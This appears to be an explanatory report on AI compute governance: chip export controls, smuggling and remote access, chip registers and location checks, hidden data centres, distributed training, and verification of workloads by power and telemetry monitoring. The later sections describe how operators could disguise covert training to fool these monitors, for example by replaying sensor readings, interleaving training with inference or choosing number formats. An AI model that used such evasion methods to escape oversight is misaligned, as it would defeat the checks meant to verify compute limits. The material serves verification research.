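The US authorities were slow to act on these suspicions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List on 23 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to export controlled goods to anyone on that list. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* summarises press reports that the Commerce Department had earlier paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had held up the listing for months.

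### Chip registers

Sastry and colleagues proposed an international register of AI chips, which would make missing chips easier to notice. The manufacturer would give each chip a hard-to-forge identity, such as a secret cryptographic key stored in the silicon, and would record the chip and its first buyer in the register. Owners would then report every sale, move and disposal. The register would show how many chips exist and who is responsible for each one.

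A register cannot prove that a chip is where its owner says it is, but it makes inspections efficient. Suppose a company has declared 10,000 chips and secretly sold 5% of them. An inspector picks 59 entries at random and asks to see those chips. The probability that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.

If the company has sold only 1%, the inspector needs to check about 300 chips for the same probability. The sample hardly grows with the size of the site, so it would be nearly the same for 100,000 chips. The calculation assumes that the owner can't bring in borrowed chips before the visit or copy one chip's identity onto another. A new register would also miss chips that went missing before it started, and nobody knows exactly how many did.

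By late 2026 the United States had only a small part of such a system. Exporters who use one of the exemptions in the November rule have to file monthly reports on advanced chips they send to five countries. The four changes BIS lists in its summary of the rule do not include a register of individual chips or a location check.

### Locating a chip by its delay

A chip can also provide evidence of its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

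maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the mainland. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the straightest path, so the chip is probably much closer than 1,500 kilometres. Several servers in different cities can narrow the area further.

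A slow answer proves very little, because it may mean that the chip has moved to China or only that the network is busy. An owner can delay an answer but cannot speed one up, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but never nearer. The weak point is the chip's key, because someone who extracts it can put another device near the server to answer in the chip's place. There must also be some consequence when a chip stops answering, because otherwise a smuggler can just disconnect it.

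In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built location-checking software of this kind, starting with its Blackwell chips. The software uses the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers, among other data. It may help honest operators keep track of their equipment, but installation is optional and smugglers will not install it. In May 2025 members of Congress from both parties had proposed the Chip Security Act, which as introduced would require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of enactment. It would also require licence holders to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

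Location checks work against smuggling because smuggling moves the chip, but they don't work against remote renting. A chip in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, would pass the check even if engineers in Beijing ran every program on it.

### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A customer abroad could therefore use the computing power as long as no controlled software or technology was transferred.

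BIS later closed a related route. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the office that receives them is in another country. BIS restated this rule in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy Blackwell chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company that had bought them.

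Chinese companies made wide use of remote access to chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Korean news report *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping these rentals, and that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had drawn attention to them. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang in December, he said there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. He called remote access a feature of the earlier policy, not a loophole.

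### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

The operator of a data centre is well placed to control who rents its chips, because it knows who pays and can cut off their access. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that companies renting out computing power act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would verify the identity of customers who use a lot of compute, keep records, report the largest training runs to the authorities and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks have similar duties to know their customers.

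The proposal relies largely on data that providers already collect for operations and billing, such as the number and type of chips a customer rented and for how many hours. From these, a provider can calculate the most compute the customer could have used without looking at its code or data. These figures are weaker evidence of what the customer used the compute for. A customer can divide its work among several providers, none of which sees the total, so someone has to combine their reports. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report it.

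In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would also have required the companies to verify the identity of all foreign customers. The department had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

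Parts of the idea came back in export law. Since January 2026, companies seeking a licence to export chips such as the H200 to China have had to give BIS a list of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. In the same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict cloud access to controlled technology. These measures select customers by nationality, whereas Heim and colleagues wanted to find anyone, including American developers, who was building a potentially dangerous model.

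### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. In a very unusual step, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI", because a recent executive order prescribes the term.

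The first requirement in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of compute to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. The group contains more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China (which here includes Hong Kong), Iran and North Korea. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is located abroad and whatever its owner's nationality.

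"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). US export law calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100, this gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100-equivalents, or a little over four of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. At 30% utilisation, that much hardware would take more than eight months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about seven years to complete one of 10²⁶. The limit is far below what a frontier training run needs. It makes more sense if the rule is also meant to restrict the running of advanced models, since a few hundred chips can serve a finished model to many users. However, four racks draw well under a megawatt, so satellite images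 could not show whether a data centre had crossed the threshold. BIS has to rely on the operators' records and on the due diligence the rule requires of them, which includes tracing each customer's direct and indirect owners.

Several provisions make the requirement harder to avoid. "Linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads over a network, count as one site, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer over several of them. A data centre also needs a licence if it begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips have arrived. The requirement also covers chips built into a foreign-made product, however small their share of its value. But the definitions that Morrison Foerster describes do not obviously cover a customer who rents less than the threshold from each of many unconnected providers. Fourteen providers,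 each just under the threshold, could together supply more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Without fast links between providers, the chips would be poorly suited to a single large training run but adequate for experiments or for serving users.

Data centres that already provided significant compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions". Certain shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period.

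The main exemption from the data centre requirement is for "commercial recommender systems", such as the programs that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop. BIS considers them harmless to national security, but they can run on the same chips as language models, and ByteDance needs both kinds of system. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know who its customer is and also what the customer is computing, which it can't learn from a billing record.

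Under the second requirement, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. A draft had also included Norway and South Africa, according to 황. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files its monthly reports. This exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so the first requirement still applies to an American company in Malaysia if it rents significant compute to Chinese customers.

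BIS will review applications for the data centre licences case by case and may approve them, so the rule's effect will depend on how the government uses that discretion. BIS has also said that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

The rule applies only to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers abroad, so it leaves out data centres in the United States, whoever rents their chips. The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates, in a report Rogelberg cites, that about 13% of China's remote access comes from American sites. Most of that is ByteDance's. The Center expects the company to rent the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. The central figure corresponds to about 150,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the estimate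 for Huawei's site at Horinger and some 200 times the threshold that applies abroad.

Some of this compute may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still holds 19.9%. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily in the United States. Chinese customers may be easiest to control when they rent at American sites, since the US government could order the operator to disconnect them.

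Smugglers can also change their routes. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center's report, expects the five-country requirement to push them towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

### Do export controls work?

The best evidence that the controls have slowed China is that it has received about 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022, against 72% for the United States. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, under foreign law, and some buyers turn to smugglers, which also suggests that the controls have had an effect. Pilz told Fortune that the Nvidia chips Chinese companies seek are "still the best thing they can get their hands on." These facts don't isolate the effect of the controls, because American companies would probably have spent more on data centres anyway.

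Critics can reply, also with good evidence, that the controls leak. Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies under different policies. In 2027 the ratio would be six to one without stricter controls, and twelve to one if Washington enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and also stopped licensing H200s. If American capacity is about the same in both cases, smuggling, remote access and licensed H200s would supply about half of the compute available to Chinese companies without stricter controls. The controls are therefore considerably weaker in practice than on paper, though a sixfold gap is still large.

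Another objection, made by Huang and others, is that the controls will help Chinese chip-makers in the long run, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and the extra sales will pay for better Chinese chips. The United States would then lose both revenue and influence. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to establish because nobody can observe how Chinese chip-making would have developed without the controls. Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a goal long before 2022, and Rhodium Group describes it as trying to forgo American chips now to build up its own industry. It would probably pursue that goal under looser controls too, though perhaps with less urgency.

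Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls put more weight on the next few years. They expect AI to take over much of the work of building its successors, which could give whoever is ahead at that point a lasting advantage. Anthropic also favours limits on the speed of frontier development. It reasons that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, which would make export controls a condition for an American slowdown.

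Rhodium Group's figures for 2030 allow a rough test of the objection. In one scenario, Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict controls. Each scenario has two versions, one with slow growth in Chinese chip-making and one with fast growth.

| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip-making expands slowly | Gap in 2030 if it expands fast |
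|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 17× | 5× |

At either speed, strict enforcement leaves the larger gap. But Huang argues that the policy affects the speed, so it is fairer to compare renting and slow expansion with strict enforcement and fast expansion. By these estimates, both give a fivefold gap, so strict controls would do no worse by 2030 even if they were the only reason for China's success in making chips. They would do much better if that success depended mainly on other things, such as access to lithography machines and memory. The figures are scenarios with large uncertainties, and they stop in 2030, when a fast-growing Chinese industry might still be catching up.

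Huang's side has a better argument about control than about the size of the gap. While Chinese developers depend on American chips, Washington can monitor some of their computing and cut it off. Washington could not license, locate or disconnect chips made in China with Chinese equipment and memory, and it would need Beijing's agreement to limit the data centres that housed them.

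## Hidden, small and dispersed facilities

An agreement between the United States and China to limit data centres would work only if each government believed that the other had declared all of its sites. The data centres described in the previous sections are mostly very large, and their owners announced many of them. A party that broke the agreement would keep its extra sites secret, and might use several smaller ones instead of one large one.

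Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a facility can be before inspectors can no longer find it. They divide the enforcement of an agreement on AI hardware into three sub-problems:

- Preventing escape: nobody may use a monitored facility for forbidden work.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: every new chip must go to a monitored facility.
- Detecting hidden capacity: inspectors must find existing chips that their owners have not declared.

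They expect searching for hidden sites to be the first method to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. At a monitored facility, inspectors know where the chips are and can have the power cut as a last resort. New chips come from a few factories, which governments could watch or stop. Monitoring facilities and controlling chip production both cost more when the limit is low, but they still work. Hidden sites get harder to find as they get smaller, because small sites look like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of those to rule out. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared concentrate on monitoring known facilities.

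Their confidence about new chips depends on a system that tracks each one from the factory to its rack. Today's export controls fall well short of that, as the smuggling of chips into China shows. If governments built such a system, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement, because no new chips could reach a hidden site afterwards.

### Detection at four sizes

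Koopmanschap and Barten assess four sizes of facility, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The third column of the table gives the training run each could complete in 195 days at 30% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Training run in 195 days | Cooling equipment | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 10²⁷ FLOP | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Yes, and it would be difficult to conceal |
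| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Not from its appearance |

A 10-megawatt data centre stands out because its cooling plant is unusually large for the size of the building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling equipment that is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore a good reason to look more closely.

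Cooling equipment does not reveal a one-megawatt data centre, because other mid-sized buildings, such as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, use the same air-cooled chillers. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units resemble those on millions of shops and offices. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside, and they need permission to enter the airspace.

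Electricity records have a similar limit, because other businesses share data centres' high, steady demand for power. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it could come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An inspector looking for the smallest facilities would have to check all of these and a much larger number of other businesses with the same demand.

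Heat alone does not show that a site is an AI data centre. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal satellite image in which the cooling systems and transformers of a large bitcoin mine are visibly warm, as those of an AI data centre would be. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect the vibration of fans and compressors, even underground, but only from nearby, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a country.

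These are limits on power, and newer chips deliver more compute per megawatt. At Abilene's ratio, 10 megawatts support about 12,400 H100-equivalents. The same power supports about 14,000 in Google's third Omaha building, if it holds the chips Epoch AI assumes. If outsiders can only ever find sites above 10 megawatts, they will miss more compute with each generation of hardware.

### The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit

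The 10-megawatt figure comes largely from one piece of open research, a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the smallest detectable site might hold as many as 10,000 H100-equivalents or fewer than 4,000.

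Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They regard it as proof that 10-megawatt sites can be detected, and they say that more effort or intelligence agencies' methods might reveal smaller ones.

The results for large sites also need some caution, because false alarms matter as well as missed sites when searching a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 false alarms to check. Clymer's result is encouraging for recognising large sites, but inspectors would probably still need other information about where to look, as Epoch AI's researchers did in Mississippi.

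Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners try to hide their sites, nobody can rule out facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider this part of their analysis very uncertain. The upper figure is the size Epoch AI gives for Colossus 1, which it lists as the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024.

States have the best means of hiding a site. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that military data centres may hold many AI chips and that governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors. A government that expects a ban might also stockpile chips in advance. Even a government that has declared everything would struggle to convince its rivals of this while parts of its territory remain closed to them. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of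 more capable AI.

### Chips without a known owner

Inspectors could also estimate how many chips might be hidden by subtracting the chips with known owners from the number made. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

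The million is their judgement, not a count. The unit also needs correcting, because the "20.2 million chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

A million H100-equivalents makes more sense as an estimate of how much hidden compute there could be in total than as a limit on a single hidden site. That many would fill all eight buildings at Abilene and draw more than 800 megawatts, and the cooling plant and power supply would reveal such a site. Physical signs therefore set a tighter limit on a single site than the chip accounts do. But the same million could be split across ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred of 10,000, and an outsider might miss some of them.

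Even then it is not a firm ceiling, because the accounts record who owns the chips but not where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes location from its scope. A company with well-documented purchases could install some of its chips at an undeclared site, and they would still count among the 15.7 million. On the other hand, most untraced chips are probably in ordinary use at companies too small for the accounts to name. Some are not yet in use, because manufacturers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be the firm that assembles the servers.

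Epoch AI has also revised its numbers. In April 2026 it found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category of other owners. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), this had inflated the category by around a million H100-equivalents, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten suspect is missing in total. If they used the uncorrected data, the 3.36 million should be about 2.4 million.

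At the end of that month, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its chip counts. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

The researchers reached this estimate in two ways. They added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling becomes public. After allowing for false allegations and failed deliveries, this gave about 530,000. Separately, they multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumption about undetected smuggling.

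Trade statistics offer some support. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Much of this trade appears to be in small lots. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Chips sold in such small lots would end up in many places, most of them too small to find by satellite. But two alleged schemes, involving Supermicro employees and Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 300,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations, and either could have supplied a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

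The Astral Codex Ten article *Introducing Plan A* reports a more optimistic estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which believes that under a future agreement the United States and China could together find 98.5% of existing chips. This is mainly because most chips are in huge data centres and sales records would lead to the rest. With a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 300,000 would still not be found.

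The total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the untraced share stays the same, the untraced quantity grows at the same rate, and the feasibility of a secret training run depends on that quantity. Barnett makes this point about hardware in general, arguing that inspectors might track a very large share of the world's chips and still miss enough to train a dangerous model.

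Outsiders have now located many more of the chips whose owners they know. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's early figure of 15% of the world's AI compute, but that figure has since risen to 46%.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend that verification of an agreement between states focus mainly on tracking chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites, install cameras and follow new chips from the factory. One reason Scher and Thiergart give is that developers are learning to train a single model at several sites, so a search for one large building could miss the training run.

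### Training across several sites

During training, each group of chips processes some of the data and calculates corrections to the model's weights. The groups combine their corrections before continuing, and can do this several times a second. Links between sites are slower than the network inside a data centre, and ordinary internet connections are slower still.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen if the participants used home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second and no special methods. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Each participant has to send and receive a 32-bit correction for every weight:

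2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Training took roughly 235,000 such updates, so the communication alone would last some 5,000 years.

Researchers have greatly reduced the data that sites must exchange to train a model together. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results. This cuts communication by a factor of up to 500 and reduces performance only slightly. Other methods compress the updates that sites send. But the performance loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extends that trend to 10,000 sites and estimates that they would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

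The largest models trained from scratch over the internet by the end of 2025 came from Prime Intellect, Pluralis Research and Nous Research. They took between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Going into 2026, Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model on the largest active network that Epoch AI found. The network delivered about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, equivalent to 1,500 H100s at 30% utilisation.

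These projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training runs have recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade because of the supply of chips, though it expects the bandwidth problem to be manageable.

The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is comparable to the compute used to train GPT-4 and far below that of today's frontier models. A network as expensive as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody has assembled a comparable network for AI.

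This forecast is less reassuring about a government that already has hidden chips. Such a government would not need volunteers and could use faster links than home broadband. Suppose it had eight sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, about the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. At 30% utilisation, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 24 days, or in just over five weeks with the efficiency loss that DiLoCo's developers measured for eight participants. They measured it in much smaller runs, so the real loss could be greater. Still, capping each building at 10,000 H100-equivalents would not reliably prevent a run of that size.

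Some parts of AI development need even less communication. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer trains it further on the attempts that score well. Machines can generate the attempts separately, using slightly outdated copies of the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025 with more than 800 machines or clusters. Generating the attempts took about four times as much compute as the training itself. Small experiments can run at separate sites with no link between them.

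Regulators can treat linked sites as one, as the American rule of November 2026 already does for foreign data centres. This should work well for the biggest developers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Sites that large would still be visible, and a regulator would only have to count them together. Epoch AI also expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they resort to splitting training across distant sites.

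Very small sites are harder to govern. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would require owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The agreement would also ban linking smaller clusters together for training, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that this ban would be hard to enforce, because the owner of one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger.

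MIRI therefore added a limit on memory, equal to that of 16 H100s. Each cluster has to hold the model, or a part of it, in memory while training, so the limit makes unregistered clusters less useful. In MIRI's simulations, the limit means that someone secretly training a frontier-scale model would need five times as many clusters and almost twice as much money. They would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report the operation. The simulations extrapolate from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried.

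A total limit on chips is less vulnerable to dispersal, because it applies wherever the chips are. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that export controls therefore remain relevant even if developers no longer need one large site. Scher and Thiergart conclude that under an international agreement, inspectors dealing with a well-resourced state might have to monitor even data centres with around 5,000 chips. The public evidence for satellite detection begins at about twice that size, so inspectors would have to learn of many such sites from sales records, declarations or informants.

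## Checking what the machines are computing

An inspector who has counted the chips in a data centre can calculate the largest training run those chips could complete, but not whether anyone has completed it. Suppose the operator of a site with a million H100-equivalents declares that nobody used it in the past year to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At 30% utilisation, a run of that size would occupy the whole site for 47 hours, or about half a percent of the year. To confirm the declaration, the inspector has to rule out both a two-day run and the same amount of computation spread across a year of permitted work.

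The operator cannot produce a record of something that did not happen. It can account for all of its chips' time, though, and the inspector can check whether enough is left over for a forbidden run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this task into four claims that an inspector has to check:

- The declarations are accurate, so the operator really ran the programs it reported.
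- The declared work obeys the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

An operator could cheat on any of the four claims. It could report a training run as customer service, declare the run and hope that nobody notices the banned data in it, leave the run out of its reports, or carry it out at a hidden site. A sensible cheat would choose the claim that inspectors check least well, so an inspection system is about as strong as its weakest check. The previous section describes the methods and limits of searching for hidden sites, and whether declared work is allowed depends on the rules in force. At a known site, the technical difficulty is establishing that the declarations are accurate and complete.

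### Power and current

Inspectors can measure electricity use without reading anyone's data or code, and training and inference use electricity differently. For each batch of data, a training program runs the model forwards to get an answer, works backwards through it to calculate corrections, and then updates the weights. Inference only runs the model forwards. The weight update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

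Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into Nvidia chips. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other programs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. They then tried to evade it with 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. It detected at least 90% of the training in 15 families it had not been trained on, but only 43% to 87% in the hardest cases.

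This method works only if the readings are genuine. A cloud company can use it on its customers, who control only their own programs. But the owner of a data centre controls the software that reports the readings, and could replay readings from a harmless program. The classifier also flagged 3% of the runs that involved no training, so an inspector would need a way to follow up its alarms.

A sensor on the power cable can monitor computing without relying on the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the cable feeding an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. When trained on examples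 of the other disguises, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise trains a small set of added weights and hides each update among long stretches of inference. The classifier detected between 48% and 88% of those recordings, or at least 98% with an extra rule that detects the dip in power during the update.

Classifiers that learn from examples of training may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor only on permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling) and had it flag everything else. In tests, also on one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The chip was idle for all but half an hour of that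 time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is still uncertain. Even at the measured rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

The monitor's weak point is its reference recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half hour of data that sets the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one of the disguised runs. It still flagged ordinary training and raised no extra alarms, so an inspector who tested it with ordinary training would have concluded that it worked. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, and they would need a new one for each kind of work the operator wants to declare.

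A single meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, but the program still detected 87% of those runs within a day. In a small training experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

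These results are encouraging, but the researchers had to simulate the power measurements because they had none from a real facility. Other work with a regular cycle, including some large batches of inference, can cause false alarms.

None of these measurements shows what inference is being used for. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at problems are also inference. At INTELLECT-2's four-to-one ratio of inference to training compute, roughly four fifths of a run's compute would look like ordinary inference.

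Power is also a poor measure of how much computing took place. The energy per operation depends on the format and values of the numbers, and the operator controls both. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this effect on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). They found that, in the worst case, a power record cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. They also built a working example that hid work equal to 41% of declared capacity.

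The bound falls to 5.9% under several favourable conditions. For example, the inspector must be able to rerun the declared work on similar chips and must know the original clock speed, which nobody can yet observe reliably from outside. If the same percentage held for the site with a million H100-equivalents, it would equal about three weeks of the site's capacity in a year, and the forbidden run needs two days. Power meters are therefore more useful for recognising patterns in power use than for checking that a site has declared all its computing.

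### Rerunning part of the training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check what a training run involved without repeating all of it. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The procedure has four steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's built-in software saves the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. It also records a hash, a short code calculated from the data that no other data would produce in practice.
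2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the settings, the training data in order and full copies of the model at regular intervals, known as checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, examine them for tampering and read the hashes. The developer has to produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run they came from.
4. The inspectors choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training from one to the next, and compare their result with the developer's.

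If the results agree, the inspectors have good evidence of the run's size, data and settings, which they can compare with the rules. If the developer has no transcript for a snapshot, the inspectors have found undeclared work. They need the snapshots to detect such work, because rerunning declared training can only show whether the declarations are accurate.

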